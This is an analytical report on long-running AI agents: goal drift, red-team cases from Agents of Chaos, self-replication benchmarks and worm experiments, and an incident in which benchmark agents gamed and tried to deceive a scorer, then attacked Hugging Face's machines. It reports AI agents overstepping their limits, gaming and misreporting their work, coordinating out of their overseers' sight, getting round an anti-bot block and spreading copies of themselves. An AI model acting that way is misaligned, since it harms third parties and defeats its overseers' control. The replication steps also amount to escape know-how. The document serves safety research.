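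Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their figures describe what agents do after losing the limits, not how often that loss happens. The agents were not being defiant, since nothing in their context forbade the action any longer, but the other team would still lose its credits.

A longer working context would require fewer summaries, but it may not solve the problem. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which prohibitions become less effective as a conversation gets longer, even when they remain in the context.

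An agent can also remember a limit but lose its context. If the hydrology group writes "rent nothing more until Monday" in the notes file, a session on Wednesday may still obey because the agent no longer knows when the group wrote it. That wastes time but takes nobody's resources. An agent that loses its original aim and keeps one it picked up while working is more worrying.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's movement away from its original goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed a simulated investment portfolio. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available stock served only one of the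 two goals.

In one test, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while news articles and messages from unhappy stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal. None of the messages included an instruction to change goals. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. Shares of 80% and 60%, for example, would give a score of 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A firmer prompt, which stated that this was the agent's only goal, greatly reduced drift in every model.

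Another test is closer to resource acquisition. The agent's goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make profits for 2 to 64 quarters as a means to that goal, then switch back to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an agent adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 of its runs. In the hardest version, after 64 quarters of profit-making and under pressure to continue, it often failed to sell the old ones, and its score for drift through inaction was 0.72. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones. An agent that rents servers could similarly stop renting new ones once they have served their purpose but leave the existing ones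 running.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-making phase with one token (a word or piece of a word) repeated to fill the same space. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt wasn't the main problem. When they instead emptied the context before the switch but kept the portfolio and the system prompt, a longer profit-making phase no longer led to more drift. They conclude that the models were mainly continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. If this carries over to other kinds of work, an agent that has used a second key ten times may use it an eleventh time partly because it has done so before.

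Arike and colleagues advise against using their test on later models, because it was too easy even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with models from 2025. Under pressure alone, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

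When models took over from GPT-4o mini's longest goal-switching run, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they had inherited. This matters wherever one agent continues from another's history, for example when a scaffold passes a job from a cheap model to a better one.

The effect depends heavily on the setting. In a second simulation, the agent had to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, and nearly all the models recovered after taking over a run that had drifted. Menon and colleagues ran each version only five or ten times, and in both simulations the agent chose between two goals, with a fairly clear right answer. Their results are better evidence that inherited drift can happen than of how often it would happen in an office.

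Emptying the context helped in Arike and colleagues' trading task, where the agent lost its habits but kept its instructions. This is compatible with Ying and colleagues' finding that losing text did harm, because the agents lost different kinds of information. In Ying and colleagues' simulated jobs, the agent lost the limits on what it could do while keeping its progress.

### What tools put within reach

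Memory can preserve a reason to acquire a server, but an agent can't rent one without network access, money or login details. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, no agent overstepped when no forbidden action would work. This result was guaranteed, because the researchers counted only unauthorised changes that took effect, but it illustrates why tools matter. An agent can partly make up for missing tools by asking people to do things for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that couldn't register an email account on its own got one with the researchers' help.

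Two agents with the same tools can pose very different risks if their permissions differ. When an agent has a command line, permissions determine which files its commands can read, which machines they can contact and whose money they can spend. A calendar assistant might have permission only to read the calendar.

Suppose the hydrology group lets its agent read but not change the files on the shared disk, spend up to $500, contact any site on the internet, and manage machines through the group's cloud account.

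| Permission | What the agent could acquire | What it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only files | Data, and any password or key in the files | Nothing on that disk, because it can't write there |
| Capped budget | Computing time, data and paid services up to $500 | Sub-agents that run until the money is gone |
| Open network | Free accounts, free AI models, software and public data | Messages, uploaded files and published software packages |
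| Cloud account | Machines, storage and, if the account allows it, new keys | Servers and scheduled jobs that outlast the task |

The combinations matter more than the separate rows. The agent needs network access both to spend its budget and to use a key it finds in a read-only file. If it can reach the service that accepts the key, it can spend the other team's credits on top of the $500. Read-only access protects the files from damage, but an agent with an open network can still send them somewhere else.

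Self-replication also requires access to a model's weights. An agent that calls its model through the developer's paid interface can't read that model's weights, so none of the four permissions lets it copy itself. It could still download a different model with public weights and run it on a rented machine.

The group could reduce these risks by limiting network access to the cloud provider and two sites with river data. But if both teams use the same provider, the agent could still use the other team's key. To prevent that, someone would have to move the key out of the agent's reach or have the provider accept it only from the other team's machines.

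Some agents respect limits that their permissions don't enforce. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Jarvis shared storage with an email server and could probably have edited the messages there. A researcher argued that the shared storage showed Jarvis was supposed to make corrections directly, but Jarvis refused several times and used only the email interface. This is encouraging, but separate storage would have made the refusal unnecessary.

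### Two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*

Jarvis was one of six agents in the study, which took place in February 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines using OpenClaw, with persistent files, email and access to the chat service Discord. They had an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make things go wrong. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven representative cases, one of which happened after the two weeks, and five failed attempts.

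Many of the cases concern whom an agent obeys. People who didn't own the agents got them to hand over 124 email records in one case, and a bank account number and a Social Security number in another. One agent disabled its owner's email program while trying to keep an outsider's secret. After a researcher exploited its apparent guilt about a privacy violation, the same agent deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. A researcher posing as the owner got an agent to send a defamatory warning to its whole mailing list. In a case unrelated to obedience, the provider of Kimi K2.5 cut off answers on politically sensitive topics.

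Impersonation also exposed a gap in the agent's memory. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's in a channel where the agent already treated him as suspicious, the agent detected that his account number hadn't changed and refused to help. In a new private channel, it had no record of that suspicion. It accepted him as the owner, deleted its memory files and let him reassign administrative access.

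The case on wasted resources consisted of four attempts to trap agents in a loop. In the first, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and Ash sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, Ash had to keep a file's timestamp up to date and watch for the file going stale. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

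In the third attempt, an agent named Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two. It corrected the mistake after about six minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, designing a protocol for working together, and then switched off the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Flux also set up a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

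All this used computing power that the owner hadn't meant to provide, and the leftover background programs count as proliferation. But a person requested each task, and nothing suggests that the agents were acquiring computing power for some further purpose. Tool use was the feature that mattered here, because an ordinary command line lets an agent start background programs. The agents didn't check how long a small request should keep using the owner's machine.

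In the case on storage, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file and added to it after every exchange, without telling the owner. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and after the tenth the email server stopped working properly. The attachments were probably the main cause, but the agents had also let their files grow without setting a limit.

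Agents passed practices to one another in several ways. In one case, an agent named Doug was teaching another, Mira, how to download research papers when Mira ran into a test meant to keep automated programs off the site. Doug suggested another address for the same archive, which worked. The researchers present this as successful cooperation, and the harm was negligible, but it also shows how quickly one agent can teach another to get around a block.

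In a more serious case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document. He added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but it eventually complied in every case after he reworded the instructions. It sent manipulative emails to Flux and, when he added a list of banned people, removed members from the server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash shared the link and explained the document without being told to. The study records no harmful act by an agent that received the link.

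Agents can also spread caution to each other. After Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file and Mira agreed to a similar one, the two agents discussed the requests, and Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira said it would refuse in future. The researchers found no lasting entry about this in Mira's memory files, so the new policy may not have lasted beyond the conversation. A researcher also tried to get an agent to publish a disguised message that would make other agents give away information and pass on false claims. The agent decoded the message and refused, and it resisted more than a dozen variations on such attacks.

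*Agents of Chaos* aims to show that such failures can occur, and one clear example of each is enough for that. It doesn't estimate how often they occur. The researchers were trying to cause trouble and didn't document all their failed attempts. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant to deal with several users, especially untrusted ones.

The study also didn't compare the agents with similar ones that had less memory or fewer permissions, so it can't measure how much either feature contributed. Sometimes the mechanism is clear without a comparison. For example, Ash couldn't have reread the constitution in later sessions without some record of where to find it. In the hour-long exchange, the scheduled jobs probably mattered more than the memory files.

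One observation counts against the idea that such agents seek out resources. OpenClaw prompts its agents every half hour to check for anything that needs attention, and the agents can also schedule work for themselves. The researchers were surprised that the agents rarely used these opportunities to pursue goals. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions instead, even when told to act on their own.

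### Narrow permissions and expiring memory

Narrow permissions don't rely on the agent's memory or good intentions. If the cloud provider enforces a limit of two machines, the limit holds even if every summary omits it. A key that expires on Friday won't work on Saturday, whatever the notes file contains. Expiring memory can also help by removing old login details and workarounds before a later session can use them, and the trading experiments suggest that it can break a bad habit too.

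Both have drawbacks. *Agents of Chaos* accepts that restricting an agent's autonomy removes some of its value. Forgetting can also make an agent worse at its job. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, Salle and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 when it could use 260,000 tokens before compaction but only 0.38 at 160,000. Removing a model's earlier reasoning before each summary cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not affect Claude Opus 4.6's. A company therefore can't assume that a memory limit that leaves one model's performance intact will do the same for another.

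It makes more sense to delete login details and old actions early and keep the agent's instructions for longer, because deleting everything on one schedule would also delete the agent's limits. *RECAP* and *Prune the Summary, Not the History* both keep the original task prompt outside the summary, which protects any rule in that prompt but not one that a user adds partway through the task. OpenAI has trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, but a scaffold could also copy each new limit into a file that the model sees at every step. The agent should not be able to edit that file. OpenClaw's agents can rewrite their own operating instructions, which is how the false owner could change Ash's.

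For the flood model, the group could give the agent its own folder instead of the shared disk, an account limited to two machines, and keys that expire after thirty-six hours. When the provider refuses another machine at hour fourteen, the agent can continue on a smaller one or write to the group. If the refusal comes at two in the morning, the job might lose six hours waiting for a reply, which matters little for a study of forty years of river data. For an agent that repairs a company's website at night, a six-hour wait would defeat the purpose. Such a company will probably grant broader access, and it would do better to let that access expire after each repair than to leave it open all year.

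## Tests in which agents were told to copy themselves

A key that expires on Friday stops an agent from renting more machines, but it has no effect on a copy that is already running outside the group's account. Such a copy is the product of self-replication, which takes five things:

- a machine with enough memory to run the model;
- access to that machine, by renting it, receiving a login or breaking in;
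- a running model, which means getting the weights onto the machine and making the software that runs them work;
- continued operation, so that nobody removes the copy before it has done anything;
- repetition, in which the copy makes a further copy.

Researchers usually test only some of these abilities at a time and supply the rest themselves. In the studies below, they also told the agents to copy themselves, so the results show whether agents can do so, not how likely they are to try without being told.

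### Copying with access supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely downloadable models could already copy themselves. They told an agent based on each model to replicate itself in ten trials. The agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine. Ten trials per model are too few to say much about the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are roughly 24–76% and 60–98%.

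The agents already had their own weights and access to the place where the copy would go. A critique posted online, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, grants that they copied their weights and scaffold onto a separate filesystem and adapted when they hit errors. But it points out that they didn't meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication, which includes making money and buying computing power with it. That seems right, since the trials covered the third item on the list but not the first two.

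In 2025 the Fudan group tested 32 systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. One of the 11 succeeded 70% of the time using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights), less than half the size of the models in the first study.

Studies differ widely in what they count as a copy. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) built *SOCK*, a benchmark that rates from 0 to 5 how far an agent can copy itself and, on a second scale, how long the copy lasts. The easiest of its five tasks is to duplicate a program file in the same folder, and the hardest kind of copying it tests is to place a file in a neighbouring container, a sealed-off environment on the same network. Eight models passed 26 of 40 attempts between them and reached level 2 on both scales, the highest level the tasks covered. No task required moving a model's weights, and the researchers left out buying computing power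 because it was too complex to simulate. A pass on *SOCK* therefore shows competence with files and background processes, which most coding agents need.

### Testing the parts separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench that tests the parts of replication separately. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the systems that hold them, installing the model on new machines, and staying there for long periods. In their 2025 paper on the benchmark, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

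The best-known result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The score is generous because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With one attempt at each task, the same agent would complete four such tasks in a row about once in 40,000 tries. UK AISI says that success on every component wouldn't guarantee that an agent could copy itself from start to finish.

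The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website. They struggled to install themselves on a machine and keep their access to it. One of the harder tasks tested the fifth item on the list by requiring an agent to place copies of itself across a network and then checking whether a copy could do the same.

By December 2025, success on the institute's replication tests had risen to over 60%, from under 5% two years earlier, according to its first trends report, as described in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still judged models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they had trouble getting into a new computing resource and staying there. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

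The rise and the caution are compatible, because an average over tasks can be high even when agents fail at a necessary step. An agent that always obtained a server but always lost it within an hour would have a fairly high average and leave no lasting copies.

### Breaking in first

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, tested the steps together. In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent to break into a server, find login details there and install a model with its scaffold. They supplied the server's address, a graphics processor (GPU) powerful enough for the model, and a web application with one easy weakness and no defences. They also placed the login details where a successful intruder would find them. Without human help, the agent had to find the weakness, choose how to move the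 weights and get the new copy to answer queries.

The Qwen agents copied themselves, but agents that run on Claude or GPT can't read their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT scores therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, which is most of the work of self-copying.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
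|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
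| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report rates that exclude refusals, which makes sense for a test of capability. Excluding them matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. Refusals did little to stop the Qwen models, because the researchers could get past them by presenting the task as a contest or a safety evaluation.

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance, even with only 36 runs per model. Better hacking explains little of it, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 already took full control of the server every time they tried. Opus 4 moved the weights in only 22% of runs. Opus 4.5 moved them in 86%, but then usually failed to get the copy to answer. Most of the improvement was in transferring large files and getting unfamiliar software to run, which is ordinary system administration that customers want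 agents to do.

When the Qwen agents failed after the break-in, it was usually because their context filled up or the transfer took too long. Air and colleagues distinguish these failures from limits of capability, but that distinction is slightly too lenient, since an agent that forgets what it was doing has still failed. With the largest Qwen model, the most runs failed at the point where the agent that had broken in handed the job to a sub-agent. Of the 30 runs that took full control of the server, only 12 got as far as a sub-agent that found the model files. Better memory could plausibly prevent many of these failures without any change to the model.

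To test whether copies could copy themselves again, the researchers saved the state of a server that had received a copy, and started the copy from there against a new target. The largest Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the targets also differed. The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada and let it run. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each copy attacking the next machine. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed about one time in 27. The run is good evidence that chains are possible, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often they succeed.

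In a few runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of sending them across. This is failure recovery, or at least flexibility. So blocking large transfers out of a compromised machine wouldn't stop a public model from being copied.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, left the agent much more to find for itself. (A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine.) The researchers released the agent into an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and household-type devices, and gave each machine common weaknesses. The agent ran on its own for seven days in each of fifteen trials. On average, it took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, and the longest chain of copies was seven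 generations.

The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, and models of this size had been dismissed in earlier evaluations as too weak. Such models forget login details they have found and retry methods that have already failed. To compensate, Guan and colleagues built a scaffold with a memory that kept discoveries between calls to the model, prompts that supplied technical knowledge when the model needed it, and tools for transferring files and starting the copy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in a summary of what appears to be this study that ready-made helpers did part of the copying.

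Only machines with a GPU received the model. Copies on weaker devices sent their requests to one of those machines, so disconnecting the right server would have stopped many of the 20.4 copies. Under the narrow definition of self-replication, some of them were only partial copies. This arrangement let the worm use devices that couldn't run a model, and a real worm would probably spread the same way.

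### Cheap devices

Anthropic's red team, a group that looks for dangerous uses of AI, asked whether an AI model needs powerful servers to copy itself. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) suggests that small models may be months away from copying themselves across internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. This conclusion depends on combining the results of three experiments.

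In one test, a model with nine billion parameters had to get a model running on nine kinds of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese account, *Claude团队又搞事*, it installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself.

In another test, the researchers themselves divided Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, among fifteen television boxes that cost about $55 each, and ran it on them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. An agent can use more than 34,000 tokens on a single hard task.

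In the remaining experiment, an agent started on a network of eight simulated Android devices, each with an access port left open, and had to spread a model to all of them. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama model, because its own weights take up over a terabyte. No smaller open-weight model finished without GLM-5.2 directing it.

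A large model can direct the spread of a small one, and a small model can do many of the steps, but nobody has shown a small model spreading itself across cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman say the smaller models made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Palisade's figures give the forecast some support. Qwen3.5-35B took over the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor of the same size took over the target in 81% and produced a copy in 13%. But matching GLM-5.2 on a test where the targets were left open to attack is still some way from spreading through real home computers.

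Outside experts disagreed more about the importance of the finding than about the trend. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company evaluates models, said he would start to worry in the summer of 2027, a little later than Anthropic's date. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied the Mirai network of hijacked devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, expects self-replicating models to appear, but he objected that the method of entry was trivial and that a model split across many machines is not much like a worm. He thinks AI will mostly change who adapts malicious software to new devices, which people have done by hand until now.

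Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post interesting but said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). He has a point about the presentation. The post followed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI might take over "the entire internet" within a year, but its experiments show nothing close to that.

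### When copies multiply

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before someone removes it. Call that average R. If a copy tries to replicate every T hours, succeeds with probability s and survives for L hours, then

R = sL/T.

Suppose an attempt takes 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time. R exceeds 1 if copies survive for more than about 56 minutes on average, and it is about 259 if they survive for an average of ten days.

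When R is below 1, the population dies out, and the total number of copies averages 1/(1 − R), counting the first. That is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the population can still die out. If a copy's hourly chances of replicating and of being removed stay constant, a population that starts from a single copy dies out with probability 1/R, which is one half when R is 2. Releasing a hundred copies at once reduces this early risk.

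Palisade built a public simulator from its measured success rates and copying times. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in this simulation, which means the population doubled about every 53 minutes. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,300 after sixteen rounds, or twelve hours.

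The simulator's result therefore comes almost entirely from its two input measurements and the assumption of unlimited targets. Another twelve hours at the same rate would give about 170 million copies, each on its own server with suitable GPUs. The result is a very loose upper limit, and Palisade does describe it as an upper limit.

Growth was much slower in the Toronto experiment, where targets were limited and the agent had to find them. It went from one machine to about 21 in seven days, an average doubling time of 38 hours. Growth was presumably faster at first and slowed as the network ran out of machines to take over.

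Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double within days. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of their work, gives 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model just to get a copy running, and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. It also reports that the share of successful installations rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation of a nine-billion-parameter model passed its notes to the next.

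A rough calculation, assuming 40 hours per attempt and ignoring the time to find and enter a device, shows how much the notes might matter. With a 45% success rate, the population doubles about every 3.1 days, and copies have to last 3.7 days on average for R to exceed 1. At 84%, it doubles every 1.9 days, and copies need to last only two days. If someone typically removes a copy after three days, the population grows with the notes but not without them.

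With a doubling time of two days, a single copy would take about four weeks to become 13,000. That gives defenders time to respond if somebody notices, but the owner of a television box has no particular reason to check it while it still plays films.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Most of the criticism of Palisade's study concerns the planted weaknesses. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less frightening outcome in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree. They say real web applications rarely leave login details where theirs did, and an intruder would usually need several more steps.

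They consider finding targets a bigger obstacle. Their agents were given an address, but an agent on the open internet would have to search for machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right GPUs, and only a small share of servers are. If each attempt takes 45 minutes and a copy survives for ten days, the formula for R implies that more than about one attempt in 320 must succeed to sustain replication. An agent that attacked machines at random might well fall below that rate. An agent that could tell which machines were worth attacking would do better, but neither Palisade's experiment nor Anthropic's tested whether agents can do this.

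Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite. That figure is an unreliable guide to how long a copy would survive, because a copy is more conspicuous than most intruders. It moves a very large file, keeps a GPU busy and scans the network. But companies that work with AI move large files and keep GPUs busy every day, and the agents in the study varied how they transferred the files and set up the copies. Copies could also survive after one is detected, because a defender who finds one in Finland still has to find the one in India and get somebody there to switch it off.

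A model's size limits how fast it can be copied and which machines it can be copied to. The largest Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in 16 minutes, while a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second needs 13 hours. GLM-5.2 would need the combined memory of at least 250 television boxes, even if each had four gigabytes and ran nothing else.

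An agent can also spread without copying its model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that about 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. An agent could instantly copy those files to a new machine and keep calling the same commercial model. This is far easier than copying weights, but unlike a copy with its own weights, the new agent still depends on the model's provider, which can stop it by cutting off the account.

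A copy's running costs depend on whether it rents hardware or hijacks it. In METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model, agents acquire resources and evade efforts to shut them down, so a copy has to keep itself running. By Palisade's figures, a single older GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. The largest Qwen model needs two newer GPUs, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. A copy that rents has to earn enough to cover its rental costs, plus the cost of starting a successor. If a copy hijacks a machine, the owner pays, which is why Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost of each new infection at zero.

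Hijacked household devices are free but provide very little computing power. Anthropic modelled a fleet on Kimwolf, a network of about two million hijacked devices. Centrum.cz reports that such a fleet could hold around 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined output equal to at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Renting 40 of those would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices above. The fleet's advantage is that nobody could switch it all off at once, which matters to a criminal or to an agent that expects someone to try.

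### Replication in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks set out which capabilities should trigger stricter safeguards. Replication has lost most of its former prominence in them, according to a May 2026 account by Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a level of stricter security and deployment rules. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that didn't by itself require those rules, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released.

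The timing is awkward, since the measured ability rose from 6% to 81% in the Claude family over the year before that account appeared. But there is a reasonable case for the change. A copy does no harm merely by existing. The danger from a population of copies comes mostly from what they can do, such as breaking into networks, and a framework can cover those abilities directly. Holding back a closed model also does little about replication by open ones, since anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B without being bound by Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy.

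This case is weaker for the developers' own most capable models. Opus 4.6 was more than twice as good at the task as the best Qwen model, and it would be much more worrying if it were running on machines nobody controls. The main protection for these models is that an agent can't read its own weights. If someone steals or leaks the weights, that protection is gone, and the risk then depends on how well the model can install and maintain itself elsewhere. A company that no longer treats replication as a threshold has less reason to measure that ability in advance.

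Some evaluators still test for replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats it as a risk in its own right, including cases where an agent ignores quotas or an instruction not to spread. In its tests, the agent must keep a service running, either under changing demand or while an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service. Copying is one way to do this, and the agent has to decide how much to copy.

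## Cases in which agents overstepped without being told to

Accidents are the best evidence of what agents do when nobody has told them to take anything or copy themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had targeted real systems or people outside the test. The relevant questions about each incident are what people had told the agent to do, what it gained or spread, whether that served the task, and which features of long-running agents were present.

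In all of these tests, the agents were told to break into something, and they overstepped by attacking targets outside the task. The testers had also switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how far an agent will go beyond its assignment, but weaker evidence about the flood-model agent, which nobody has asked to attack anything.

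### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were instructed not to use any other method. They ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, many of them for several days.

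The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message for other agents instead of reporting that it was stuck. It left the message on the internal service from which they all installed software. Agents had been using that service as a message board since May, but the earlier messages had disappeared two days before, when staff replaced the compromised installation with a fresh one. About 1,200 agents joined the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

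Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI wasn't checking how they got it. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly inferred that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they tried to mislead the scorer. One agent with a large remaining budget coordinated hundreds of others. Some built easier versions of the programs they were meant to attack, and others tried to falsify the records.

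The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The company hosts datasets, including records of other models' attempts at similar tasks, and the agents were looking for clues there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack.

OpenAI reports that its agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, obtained administrator-level access to a computing cluster, and took company credentials, private data and four private code repositories. They stored files in a stranger's account at another company and reached the internet through a machine that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was renting. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems, where staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.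 Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

None of this appears to have helped with the task. METR found that when the period it examined ended on 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later analysis gives more weight to the scorer as a motive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly. Many had several of these motives, but understanding the scorer was the main one for roughly 60%.

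Those numbers are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, assigned the labels, and METR's team had no time to inspect them carefully. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

Some of what the agents wrote is clear without a classifier. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

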